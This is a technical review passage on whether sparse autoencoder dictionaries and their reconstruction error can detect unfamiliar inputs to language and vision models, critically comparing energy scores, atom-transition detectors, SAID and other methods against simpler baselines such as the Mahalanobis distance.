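To test a shift away from the training data of both the model and the dictionary, Suresh and colleagues trained an eight-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos. They fitted their dictionaries to the same stories, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens, the model's limit.

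They then corrupted a chosen share of the words in each test story, with one typo per word. A typo either swaps two neighboring letters, replaces a letter with one from a nearby key, or changes the capitalization of some or all of the word. None of these changes the number of letters, and the model reads one character at a time, so a corrupted story has as many tokens as the clean one and every token keeps its position. This rules out the position effects described above. Some of the typos are large, though, such as turning "house" into "HOUSE", which changes five tokens.

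At layer 6, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more atoms than clean ones, and the increase was almost proportional to the share of words with typos. Suresh and colleagues averaged the results over 50 stories and 50 random placements of the typos.

This figure counts the different atoms active anywhere in a story, so it can rise even when L0, the number active per token, stays the same. For example, if every token has exactly ten active atoms, and a clean story uses 200 different atoms while its corrupted version uses 260, the count rises by 30% but L0 stays at ten. The result therefore shows that typos make the codes more varied across a story, but not that each token needs more atoms.

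It is also unclear which dictionary produced the result. The method description lists 4,096 atoms per dictionary, but the table of training settings lists 2,048 for layer 6. The difference matters because both the count and the error depend on a dictionary's width.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the error and the code in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

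Here $s$ is the median error on the dictionary's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which atom $i$ is active. The error term is 1 for a token with the median error and 3 for a token with three times that error.

The atom term multiplies each atom's strength by a weight that depends on how rare the atom is. With natural logarithms, the weight is 6.9 for an atom active on one example in a thousand, 2.2 for one in ten, and zero for one in two. Without the factor $z_i$, the sum would have a simple meaning. If atoms became active independently of one another, the improbability of a support $S$ would be

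$$-\log P(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} + \text{constant}.$$

This roughly approximates the part of the likelihood that reconstruction error omits. Multiplying by the strength is not part of that model, but it lets the score detect a familiar atom at an abnormal strength, which the reconstruction error can miss. This works only if the atom is active on fewer than half of the examples.

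When $p_i$ exceeds one half, the weight becomes negative and the atom lowers the score. This is reasonable in the independent model, since the absence of such an atom would be more surprising than its presence. But the weight is multiplied by $z_i$, so the score falls further as the atom activates more strongly. For example, a token with three times the median error, a rare atom ($p_i = 0.001$) at strength 2 and a very common one ($p_i = 0.9$) at strength 5 scores about $3 + 13.8 - 11.0 = 5.8$. If the common atom has strength 10 instead, the score falls to about −5.2, so an abnormally strong activation makes the token look more familiar than a normal one does. Few atoms may be this common if $p_i$ is a share of tokens, but many more would be if it is a share of whole stories.

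The formula fails when $p_i$ is 0 or 1. An atom that was never active on the training examples has an infinite weight, so any activity from it makes the score infinite, and an atom that was active on every example has a weight of minus infinity. A working detector needs to keep $p_i$ away from these values, and its results could depend on how it does so.

### Scores for typos and other styles

The average scores rise with each of the shifts that Suresh and colleagues tried:

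| Text | Model | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stories | small GPT-2, layer 6 | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | small GPT-2, layer 6 | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in 50% of words | small GPT-2, layer 6 | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | small GPT-2, layer 6 | 600.4 |
| Clean stories | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 771.8 |
| Stories with typos in 80% of words | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 858.9 |

Scores for the two models are not comparable, because $s$ and the $p_i$ come from different dictionaries. Within the small model, a children's story with a typo in every other word scores higher than modern poetry. A human reader would probably find the misspelled story much closer to the training text, so the score seems to depend heavily on surface form. This may also be true of Shakespeare's score, since plays have speakers' names, colons and short lines as well as an unfamiliar style. A control that gave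 a children's story the layout of a play could show how much the layout matters.

Means don't show how well a detector would work. For that, Suresh and colleagues compared the AUROC of their score with those of two established ones, the Mahalanobis distance and entropy:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
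| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score is better in both cases, but the Mahalanobis distance comes close without a dictionary. Entropy presumably means the uncertainty of the model's next-letter predictions. The prediction loss on the letters that actually follow would be a more natural baseline, since a model trained on clean spelling should assign low probability to most typos, but Suresh and colleagues do not report it.

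With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean catches 99.8% of corrupted stories and wrongly flags 2.3% of clean ones. The paper gives no such figures for typos in 20% of words. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.815 means a threshold catching 95% of the corrupted stories would also flag about 65% of the clean ones. Each score is averaged over a whole story, which smooths out differences between tokens, so a short prompt would give a noisier score.

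With typos in 20% of words, the energy score had a correlation of only −0.07 with the Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that their score measures something distinct. It's also a reason to use both scores. If they were independent and normally distributed within each group, combining them would raise the AUROC from 0.815 to about 0.87. With typos in 80% of words, the correlation was 0.66, so combining the scores would help less, and there was very little room for improvement anyway.

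Refitting the dictionary from three other random starting points gave nearly identical distributions of scores, which is reassuring because individual atoms often differ between runs. Detectors for different layers also agreed closely on which stories had typos in 80% of words, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.87 to 0.98. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because two detectors that were each right 98.8% of the time (the layer 6 detector's accuracy at its best threshold) would have a kappa of about 0.95 even if their mistakes were unrelated.

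### How much of the score is error?

Suresh and colleagues say that reconstruction error rises with typos and is higher for Shakespeare and poetry than for the stories. But they give numbers only for the combined score and the count of atoms, so their results don't show how well reconstruction error would work alone.

The size of the scores suggests that the reconstruction error contributes little. If the scores follow the formula as written, the error term is 1 for a token with the median error. Its average on clean stories should also be near 1 unless a few tokens have enormous errors, so almost all of their mean score of 527.9 must come from the atoms. Typos in half of the words raise the mean by 40.8. The average error would have to rise by about 20 times the median to account for even half of that increase.

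Under another reading, the error term dominates the score instead. The paper describes the error in words as the "mean squared gap", which could mean an average over the 512 coordinates. If $s$ is such an average and the numerator is the full squared length, the error term adds 512 to a typical token's score, or 97% of the total. For Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, the same reading gives a typical token an error term of 4,096, more than five times the mean score of 771.8. The first reading therefore fits both models better. Under either reading, one term dominates, although the normalization was meant to put the two terms on a similar scale.

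Separate numbers for the error would still need careful interpretation, because these dictionaries use the L1 penalty, whose shrinkage adds to the error with every active atom. With their setting of $\lambda = 2.5$, it adds about 1.56 per atom if the atoms are perpendicular. One way to remove this effect is to keep the same active atoms and recompute their strengths without a penalty.

The results for longer texts do include the error as a separate measurement. Both the error and L0 rose in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, so the dictionaries used more atoms but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

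### Do the extra atoms mean anything?

In their lay summary, Suresh and colleagues write that atypical inputs force models to use "unnecessary, spurious concepts". The count of atoms doesn't establish this, because many of the additional atoms could accurately describe the corrupted text. If a typo turns "from" into "form", atoms related to "form" describe what is on the page. If it turns "house" into "hosue", the model may have to represent several possible words until it has processed enough letters to identify the right one. If the model was trained on misspelled text, there could also be atoms for misspelling itself. Suresh and colleagues gave corrupted exam questions to GPT-5-thinking-nano, an OpenAI model, and note that most of its reasoning traces suggest it detected the typos.

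Some extra atoms probably are spurious, but for different reasons. For example, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, an atom may be weakly active because the model has low confidence, or it may be active because the dictionary is imperfect. The arrow atom that became active on "leep" looks like the second kind, since GPT-2 was working normally at that position and the error was in the encoder. The number of active atoms can therefore rise without any new confusion in the model.

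Suresh and colleagues also cite falling accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, when its questions contain typos. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. The number of active atoms in Llama also rose. But typos could cause both changes independently. A stronger test would be to check whether, at a fixed rate of typos, the model more often fails the questions that activate more extra atoms. Accuracy also seems to follow a different pattern from the nearly proportional rise in atoms in the small model. Corrupting the first 5% of words caused more than half of GPT-4o mini's total loss, and going from 5% to 75% lowered its accuracy only to 68.8%.

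Changing the code itself is a more direct test. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on passages produced by automatic speech recognition, which contain misheard and split words. The training pushed the codes at layer 19 toward the average code of the clean originals, the same procedure they applied to prompts that defeat safety training. The share of exactly correct answers to questions about the noisy passages rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. It rose almost as much on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%, although suppressing spurious atoms should have helped little there. Only about one percentage point of the improvement is specific to the transcription errors, so most of it must have another cause, perhaps a better fit to the answer format.

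One could test what the extra atoms do by removing them from the code in the small model and measuring the prediction loss on the letters after a typo. A lower loss would mean the atoms were interfering with prediction, while a higher loss would mean the model was using the information they carry.

### Fine-tuning on high-scoring stories

An unfamiliarity score might also help choose training examples. Suresh and colleagues sorted corrupted stories by energy score into ten equal groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each. They excluded the typos from the loss so that the model would learn to read misspelled text without learning to produce it. They then tested each copy on a different set of corrupted stories covering the full range of scores.

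At layer 6, training on stories that scored above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. With typos in 80% of words, the highest group also reached the lowest group's final loss in two thirds of the training steps. In some middle layers, however, the best results came from stories with scores in the middle of the range.

Selecting stories by energy score seemed to work better than selecting them by Mahalanobis distance or entropy. With typos in 80% of words, the loss from the best energy group was 3.2% below that of the lowest energy group, compared with gaps of 1.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% for entropy. However, each figure compares a method's best group with its own lowest group. The energy score could have the largest gap because its lowest group is especially unhelpful, even if its highest-ranked stories are no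 better than those selected by Mahalanobis distance. Absolute losses would settle this, and a random tenth of the stories would be a useful baseline.

High-scoring stories might also help simply because they are more corrupted. Each affected word has one typo, but a typo can change one letter or all of them, so some stories are more heavily corrupted than others at the same nominal rate. If the more corrupted stories score higher, they also give the model more practice at reading corrupted text. The fine-tuning results would then confirm that the score tracks the amount of corruption, but would not show that reconstruction error adds anything beyond that.

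### Llama and a dictionary fitted to chat

When Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped more than in the small model. They attribute this to Llama's broad training data, which probably included many typos. Another possible explanation is that Goodfire fitted the dictionary to chatbot conversations, in which people often type carelessly, so it may have learned to reconstruct misspelled words even if they are difficult for Llama.

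The score for clean stories also depends on the dictionary's training data, here the conversations, because $s$ and the $p_i$ come from that data. Atoms for fairy-tale openings or talking animals are probably rare in chat and so carry large weights. The 771.8 for clean stories may therefore already include a penalty for being stories, and it cannot serve as the score of familiar text. The rise to 858.9 still shows that typos move the activations further from those on chat, but it doesn't show how far they lie from Llama's own training data. Recomputing $s$ and the $p_i$ on clean stories would give a better baseline without refitting the dictionary.

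Typos also change how Llama's input divides into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled one may break into several rare pieces. The corrupted text then has more tokens, which alone can raise the count of different atoms active anywhere in it. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions the model may have memorized, typos in 75% of words increased the count by about 10%. Longer token sequences could explain part of that increase. The small model doesn't have this problem because its tokens are single characters.

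The effect of a mismatch between chat and other text is hard to predict. He et al. tested one in the opposite direction, applying dictionaries fitted to the base model on general text to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 real conversations. Outside the last layer, they found that L0 did not increase significantly, and that substituting the reconstructions did not harm the model's predictions significantly more. At layer 15, substitution raised prediction loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model, though they caution that chat may tolerate imperfect reconstructions better. They did not report the reconstruction error for this test, so a detector based on error might still respond to the change.

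A commenter on the GPT-2 experiment proposed a way to separate text that is new only to the dictionary from text that is also new to the model. Researchers would fit one dictionary to part of the model's training data and test it on the rest, then fit another to all the training data and test it on text the model wasn't trained on. The small story model would suit this well. Researchers could train a second copy on stories with typos, fit its dictionary only to clean stories, and measure how much the error rises when typos are new only to the dictionary.

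## Detection benchmarks: error, codes and simpler scores

Controlled shifts change one property of the input at a time, so they show what a dictionary responds to. Researchers choose between detectors using benchmarks, which test different methods on the same task with a fixed set of familiar inputs and several sets of unfamiliar ones. Most dictionary-based detectors in these benchmarks compute the sparse code without running the decoder, so they don't measure reconstruction error. The benchmark results are still relevant to reconstruction error because they show how well a detector can do with the code alone, or with no dictionary.

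### Tracking atoms from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector of this kind for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It needs examples of the text an assistant is meant to handle, but no unfamiliar text and no changes to the model. For each input, the detector takes these steps:

- It encodes every token's block output, using a published dictionary of about 16,000 atoms for each layer.
- It averages the codes over all tokens, which leaves one list of strengths per layer.
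- It removes atoms that are active on a large share of general text, because they carry little information about the topic.
- It keeps the ten strongest remaining atoms in each layer and records only which ones they are.
- It scores how typical the step from one layer's ten atoms to the next layer's ten is.

The last step uses a table of counts from familiar text. For atom $i$ in one layer and atom $j$ in the next, the estimated probability of the transition is

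$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D},$$

where $C(i,j)$ is the number of familiar texts with both atoms in their top tens, $N(i)$ is the sum of these counts over all $j$, and $D$ is the number of atoms. The constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over the 100 pairs at each step and then over all steps.

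Suppose there are 1,000 familiar texts, atom $i$ is in the top ten for 500 of them, and $\alpha$ is 1. A pair that occurred in 400 texts contributes about 4.0 to the average, and a pair that never occurred contributes 10.0. If atom $i$ had never been in the top ten, the contribution would be 9.7. With this smoothing, a new atom raises the score no more than a new combination of familiar atoms does.

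Reconstruction error has the opposite bias. It can reveal a direction that the dictionary lacks, but in the three-dimensional example it missed $(0,2,2)$, which combines two common atoms that had not been seen together. The table of transitions roughly models which atoms occur together, the part of the likelihood that the error omits. The model is rough because averaging over tokens removes the information about which atoms were active on the same token, and the table only counts pairs in adjacent layers.

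Shaheen and Mendelson also tried a cruder score, which only checks whether an atom or combination ever appeared in familiar text. Over 12 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar sets, checking single layers gave an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs in adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, and checking across three layers gave 0.913. FPR95 for adjacent pairs was still 0.39.

The improvement from single atoms to pairs may not come entirely from the transitions. A single chance appearance puts an atom on the list of familiar atoms, so the list fills up with incidental ones. There are far more possible pairs, so a list of pairs fills up more slowly and stays selective for longer. A single-layer score that accounts for how often each atom appears would be a fairer comparison.

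Models with a longer memory did no better than the transition table. On four tests with AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics, the table averaged an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent network that predicts the next layer's atoms and 0.912 for a sequence-memory model called HTM.

### Against a fine-tuned copy of the model

The main rival in the study is a likelihood ratio. It requires a second copy of the language model, fine-tuned on the familiar text, and compares the probabilities that the two copies give to an input. If fine-tuning has hardly raised the probability, the input is probably foreign to the domain. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with the four AG News tests averaged, are:

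| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, transitions | AUROC, likelihood ratio | FPR95, transitions | FPR95, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| One AG News topic | The other topics | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Five SNIPS intents | Two other SNIPS intents | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
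| ROSTD in-domain requests | ROSTD out-of-domain requests | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 150 CLINC150 intents | Requests outside all 150 | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

When the unfamiliar text comes from another collection, the likelihood ratio is almost perfect and the transition score is clearly worse. The transition score also does much better on single sentences from film reviews than on whole reviews, with the share of newsgroup posts wrongly flagged rising from 11% to 62%. Newsgroup posts are usually longer than a sentence, and using whole reviews removes some of that difference, so part of the score's success on single sentences may come from recognizing length or format.

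The ranking reverses on AG News, where all texts are short news items. Fine-tuning on sports news probably also teaches the copy the general style of news items, which would raise the probability it assigns to business news too. The ten strongest atoms per layer are apparently more specific to the topic.

Some of the remaining mistakes on AG News are disputable. Shaheen and Mendelson looked at the science and technology items that the detector, fitted to business news, scored as most familiar. Many were reports of company earnings, such as a story about higher profits at Intel. Conversely, business stories about software releases and phone networks passed as technology news. The labels overlap, so no detector should be expected to separate such items perfectly.

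To explain these cases, they also used published descriptions of the atoms to translate the most influential transitions into words. But they picked the pairs with the highest $-\log p$, which are the least typical and raised the score most, so those pairs cannot explain why the score was low. The articles' content is better evidence for overlapping labels.

### Why CLINC150 defeats the detector

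CLINC150 contains requests to an assistant in 150 narrow categories, or intents, including banking queries, authentication problems and mechanical instructions. With Gemma 2 2B, a threshold that catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests would also reject 83% of the legitimate ones (the FPR95). Shaheen and Mendelson also report that the area under the precision-recall curve fell almost to zero, at 0.013. This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.739 unless out-of-scope requests were extremely rare in that run, so the AUROC and FPR95 are more reliable evidence.

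They attribute the failure to the atoms being coarser than the intents. Many intents activate overlapping sets of abstract atoms, so their paths through the layers look alike and no stable pattern marks the boundary of the domain. They regard this as a fundamental limit of the approach whenever the categories are much finer than the atoms.

The detector only has to recognize a request that belongs to none of the 150 intents, though, not tell the intents apart. Another explanation is that all 150 intents share one table of transitions, which may cover so many pairs that few transitions look new. Older autoencoders had similar trouble when the normal data came from several classes. One could test this by fitting a separate table to each intent and using the lowest of the 150 scores. A large improvement would suggest that the pooling is the problem, while little change would suggest that the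 atoms are.

Gemma 2 9B does better than the smaller model on CLINC150, with an AUROC of 0.836, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to its greater capacity. But it does worse on the other three near-OOD collections (on SNIPS, for example, AUROC falls from 0.970 to 0.900), so capacity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Shaheen and Mendelson used only dictionaries with about 16,000 atoms. They suggest trying wider ones, which would test more directly whether the atoms are too coarse.

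### The comparison that is missing for language models

To check whether the dictionary helps, Shaheen and Mendelson applied the HTM model to raw activations, keeping the 32 strongest coordinates of each vector. The average AUROC on AG News fell from 0.912 to 0.753, and FPR95 rose from 0.38 to 0.64. They see this as a reason to use sparse codes. But the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so keeping only the strongest coordinates discards most of what the vector contains. The test shows that atoms are much better than coordinates for this kind of list. A detector that uses the full raw vector might still do as well as one that uses the codes, or better.

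The Mahalanobis distance is one such detector. Suresh and colleagues compared it with their energy score on stories with typos, but that score combines the error with the atoms. Neither they nor Shaheen and Mendelson report how an SAE's error alone compares with the Mahalanobis distance, the residual from principal component analysis or the error of a dense autoencoder. These studies therefore don't show whether the error adds anything to simpler scores for language models.

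The experiment would take little compute. Published dictionaries include decoders, so one could compute the reconstruction error on the same tokens that the transition detector already encodes, then average it over each text. A principal component residual and a Mahalanobis distance would need only the mean and covariance of the activations. All the scores should use the same layers and familiar texts.

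The error is probably a weak detector on AG News because the choice of familiar topic affects only the threshold. A business story has the same error whether the operator runs a sports assistant or a business assistant. The transition table is built from the operator's own examples, so it contains information about the domain that the dictionary lacks. The error might do much better on inputs that are also unlike the dictionary's training data.

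### Image classifiers: comparing codes with class averages

With image classifiers, one collection can serve as the training data for both the model and the dictionary, and as the reference set. The next two studies use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers fit a dictionary to a trained classifier's activations on these photographs and then test on images from elsewhere. An unfamiliar image is unfamiliar to both the classifier and the dictionary, so this would be a good setting for testing the reconstruction error.

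Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use only the encoder. Their method, SAID, fits a TopK dictionary to each of several layers and stores the average code of every class. For a new image, it takes the class that the classifier predicts and computes the cosine similarity between the image's code and that class's average,

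$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell \cdot \mu_{\hat c,\ell}}{\|z_\ell\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,\ell}\|},$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted class and $\mu_{\hat c,\ell}$ is its average code at layer $\ell$. A low average over the layers marks the image as unfamiliar. Cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of the atoms, so an image can have an unusually weak or strong code without affecting the score.

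On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, SAID averages an AUROC of 0.924 across eight collections of unfamiliar images. The best competing method, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, averages 0.894. Much of SAID's lead comes from handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without those three collections, its lead over the best competing method shrinks from 0.030 to 0.014.

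SAID's dictionaries may not be the reason it performs well. Karmacharya and colleagues combine several layers, while the other methods in their main comparison typically use only the last one. When they added intermediate layers to a nearest-neighbor detector, which measures how far an activation lies from stored familiar ones, it improved by more than SAID did. They also found that accuracy rises as more atoms are active, leveling off only beyond 448. For ViT-B/16, whose activations have 768 dimensions, their final dictionaries keep either 128 or 384 of 2,048 atoms active, depending on the layer. At 384, the code is only loosely sparse, and the reconstruction error might be small even on unfamiliar images.

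Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, fit one TopK dictionary to the summary token of ViT-B/16, an extra token that gathers information from all the patches and that the classifier uses to make its prediction. The dictionary has 7,680 atoms, of which 128 are active for each image. They state that they use the autoencoder to get a new description of the activation, not for its reconstruction loss.

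They observed that unfamiliar images tend to activate the typical atoms of whichever class the classifier assigns them to, but less strongly and more evenly than real members do. Their score measures only the evenness. It takes the 15% of atoms that are strongest on average in the predicted class and rescales the strengths to add up to 1, both for the image ($P$) and for the class average ($Q$). It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

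$$\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

For a class with three typical atoms in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an image that activates all three equally scores 0.07. An image with those proportions scores zero, even if it activates the three atoms at only a tenth of their usual strength and most of its code is on other atoms. The rescaling discards the difference in strength that Oh and colleagues had found.

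How the codes are compared makes a large difference. With the same dictionary, the overall AUROC is 0.873 for the divergence, 0.853 for Euclidean distance and 0.814 for cosine similarity. For SAID, cosine similarity worked best. A weak result from one code-based score is therefore poor evidence that the code lacks the signal.

### Codes and simpler scores side by side

Several of these detectors have results for ViT-B/16 on the same five image collections. Two of the collections are near-OOD, with classes that resemble ImageNet's, and three are far-OOD. The vision studies reverse the definition of FPR95 used so far. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. The last two columns give that share.

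| What the detector scores | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Unfamiliar accepted, near | Unfamiliar accepted, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.735 | 0.860 | 82% | 52% |
| Part outside the main subspace, plus class scores (ViM) | 0.770 | 0.929 | 74% | 29% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.790 | 0.927 | 66% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling vectors to length 1 | 0.799 | 0.933 | 66% | 25% |
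| Evenness of the code on the summary token | 0.790 | 0.928 | 65% | 25% |
| Similarity of codes to class averages, several layers (SAID) | 0.800 | 0.949 | 66% | 21% |

The first four rows come from *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026). The last row averages SAID's published results over the same collections. Small differences between the studies' set-ups may account for a few tenths of a point.

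On near-OOD images, neither code-based score does meaningfully better than a Mahalanobis distance that needs no dictionary. SAID is ahead on far-OOD images, but it has the advantage of using several layers. On ResNet-50, an older type of network without attention, SAID falls behind on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.643 on the harder of the two collections, compared with 0.725 for a score based only on the classifier's largest raw output.

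Oh and colleagues' method accepts 41.0% of unfamiliar images on average, which they present as the lowest share in their main table. Their appendix adds the Mahalanobis distance with rescaled vectors, whose five results there average 39.5%. Shin and Kim measured 41.2% for the Mahalanobis method, so the two methods are about equal. Rescaling a vector takes far less work than fitting a dictionary, although the dictionary may also help explain why an image looked strange.

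### The weakness of residual scores on similar images

None of the code-based studies tests the reconstruction error, but ViM uses a similar quantity, the residual from principal component analysis. It combines this residual with the classifier's class scores, so its results don't show how well the residual works alone. The evidence is also indirect because the residual comes from one large subspace rather than a dictionary's many small ones.

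On ViT-B/16, ViM's AUROC drops from 0.929 on far-OOD images to 0.770 on near-OOD images. Results for two other networks show the same pattern. On ResNet-50, ViM has a higher AUROC than the classifier's plain confidence on far-OOD images (0.926 against 0.852) but a lower one on near-OOD images (0.720 against 0.760). A residual score can therefore be among the better detectors of gross anomalies but worse than the simplest baseline on subtle ones.

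Shin and Kim attribute the drop to the directions each kind of image activates. A far-OOD image largely fails to activate the directions typical of its predicted class, so general measures of strangeness detect it. A near-OOD image activates them much as a familiar image does. For example, a photograph of an animal whose class is not in ImageNet may share its fur, ears and background with several ImageNet classes. If the main subspace contains the directions for all of these features, little of the image's activation lies outside it to be measured. A sparse dictionary should have the same difficulty whenever a few familiar atoms can describe the new animal. Shin and Kim supplement existing detectors with distances inside small subspaces built from selected atoms.

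Scores that don't use the residual also do worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance and the code-based score of Oh and colleagues each lose 14 points of AUROC, compared with 16 for ViM. Most of the drop seems to come from how similar near-OOD images are to the in-distribution ones. Using the residual makes the drop only somewhat larger on this network.

### A detector for missing runways

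Reconstruction error may be the wrong measure, even in principle, for inputs that are unsuitable because something expected is missing. Valentin and colleagues faced this situation with their landing system, whose model always returns four corner positions, even when the image shows no runway.

For each image, they average the patch activations, giving more weight to the patches that the model relies on for its answer. Matching pursuit then rebuilds this average from eight of the dictionary's 512 atoms. A classifier receives only a list of which atoms are active:

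$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the prediction is usable. Under the two constraints, an image starts out as unsuitable, and each active atom can raise $\hat p$ but not lower it. A penalty on the weights removes most atoms from the formula.

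With 34 of the 512 atoms, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96. About 78% of these atoms appear at similar rates in images from all four of the data set's sources (two simulators and two satellite services). Valentin and colleagues take such atoms to represent the runway scene itself and the others to represent visual style.

This number isn't comparable with the AUROCs above, because the classifier learned from labeled examples of both kinds. The unsuitable examples were crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the test used more crops of the same type. The detector has learned to tell whether a runway is in view, but its response to fog or a damaged camera is untested. The dictionary was also fitted to images from the same test set that supplied the suitable crops, so the result may be slightly optimistic. A linear classifier on the original 384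 numbers would show whether the atoms improve accuracy or only make the decision easier to inspect.

They used the dictionary's reconstruction error to check its quality (the dictionary explained more than 90% of the variance in held-out activations) but not to detect unsuitable images. The error might not have helped much with detection, because a crop that shows only grass and sky may consist entirely of things the dictionary can rebuild, and a missing runway adds no error.

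### Discarding the error in industrial inspection

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) directly measures how much a detector loses when it keeps a dictionary's reconstruction and discards the error. The detector is PatchCore, which looks for defects in manufactured objects. It stores the activations of patches from normal images and compares each new patch with the nearest stored one. A large distance suggests a defect.

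They fitted their dictionaries to the difference between the new activation $x$ and its nearest normal neighbor $m$, so the reconstruction error in this study is

$$\epsilon = (x - m) - D z.$$

They aimed to edit the difference by weakening atoms for harmless variation, such as glare, and strengthening atoms for defects. They added $\epsilon$ back when they rebuilt the activation, because a new defect may not resemble any in the few images used to fit the dictionary.

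Across 40 object categories, PatchCore's average AUROC was 0.872 without editing. Replacing the difference with its sparse reconstruction, which discards the error, lowered the average to 0.837. Keeping only the error and discarding the reconstruction gave 0.870. The error therefore contained information about defects, and in this case the reconstruction added very little to it.

The dictionaries were very small, however. Each had 64 atoms with four active, and De Santis and colleagues fitted it to a median of only 20 images per category, half of them with defects. On test images, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the true difference averaged only about 0.5. Even with ideal rescaling, such a reconstruction leaves roughly three quarters of the difference's squared length unexplained. Most of the original signal was therefore still in the error, so it is unsurprising that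 the detector worked almost as well with the error alone. A larger and better-fitted dictionary might leave much less of the signal in the error.

The effect also varied between objects. Among three more categories from a different benchmark, discarding the error raised the AUROC by about a tenth for circuit boards and lowered it by about 15% for metal parts.

The result also doesn't show that an ordinary SAE's error would reveal defects. PatchCore had already subtracted the nearest normal activation, so the dictionary's input was itself a departure from normal. An ordinary SAE receives the whole activation, and its error mixes unfamiliar content with the parts of familiar activations that it always reconstructs badly. De Santis and colleagues also added $\epsilon$ to the normal neighbor and ran PatchCore again on the sum, rather than using the length of $\epsilon$ as a score.

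The same study includes a detector, FRE, that does score whole activations by reconstruction error. It uses a linear autoencoder with a 220-dimensional middle layer, which makes it close to principal component analysis. On five categories, FRE had an AUROC of 0.848 and PatchCore had 0.897. Artificially corrupting the images widened the gap, with FRE at 0.749 and PatchCore at 0.843. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, since FRE used smaller images and one layer of the network, while PatchCore used two layers.

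## Can a dictionary stand for a domain?

A general dictionary's error doesn't depend on what the operator's assistant is for, so an obvious remedy is to fit the dictionary to the operator's domain. A hospital could fit one to clinical text, set a threshold on the reconstruction error, and treat any input above it as outside the assistant's scope. The dictionary's training data and the reference set would then be the same kind of data, as they were for the electric motor.

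A dictionary can stand for a domain only if its reconstruction error is low on that domain and clearly higher on everything else, including text that differs only slightly. Researchers have shown fairly well that the error is low on the domain. But they fitted their domain dictionaries to make models easier to interpret, so most of the evidence on whether the error is higher elsewhere comes from numbers they reported for other reasons.

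### A second dictionary for what the first one misses

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a general dictionary unchanged and fits a small second one to its errors on a single domain. The reconstruction is the sum of the two dictionaries' outputs. The second dictionary has 1,024 atoms. About five of them are active per token, compared with about 50 in the general dictionary. The second dictionary's decoder has no constant vector, so it adds nothing when none of its atoms is active.

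They tried this on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, with a general dictionary that they had fitted to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They also tried it on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary from Llama Scope. Each second dictionary learned from a billion tokens of chemistry text, Russian web pages or United Nations debates. The share of variance explained was:

| Text | Qwen, general dictionary | Qwen, with second dictionary | Llama, general dictionary | Llama, with second dictionary |
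|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717 to 0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671 to 0.676 |

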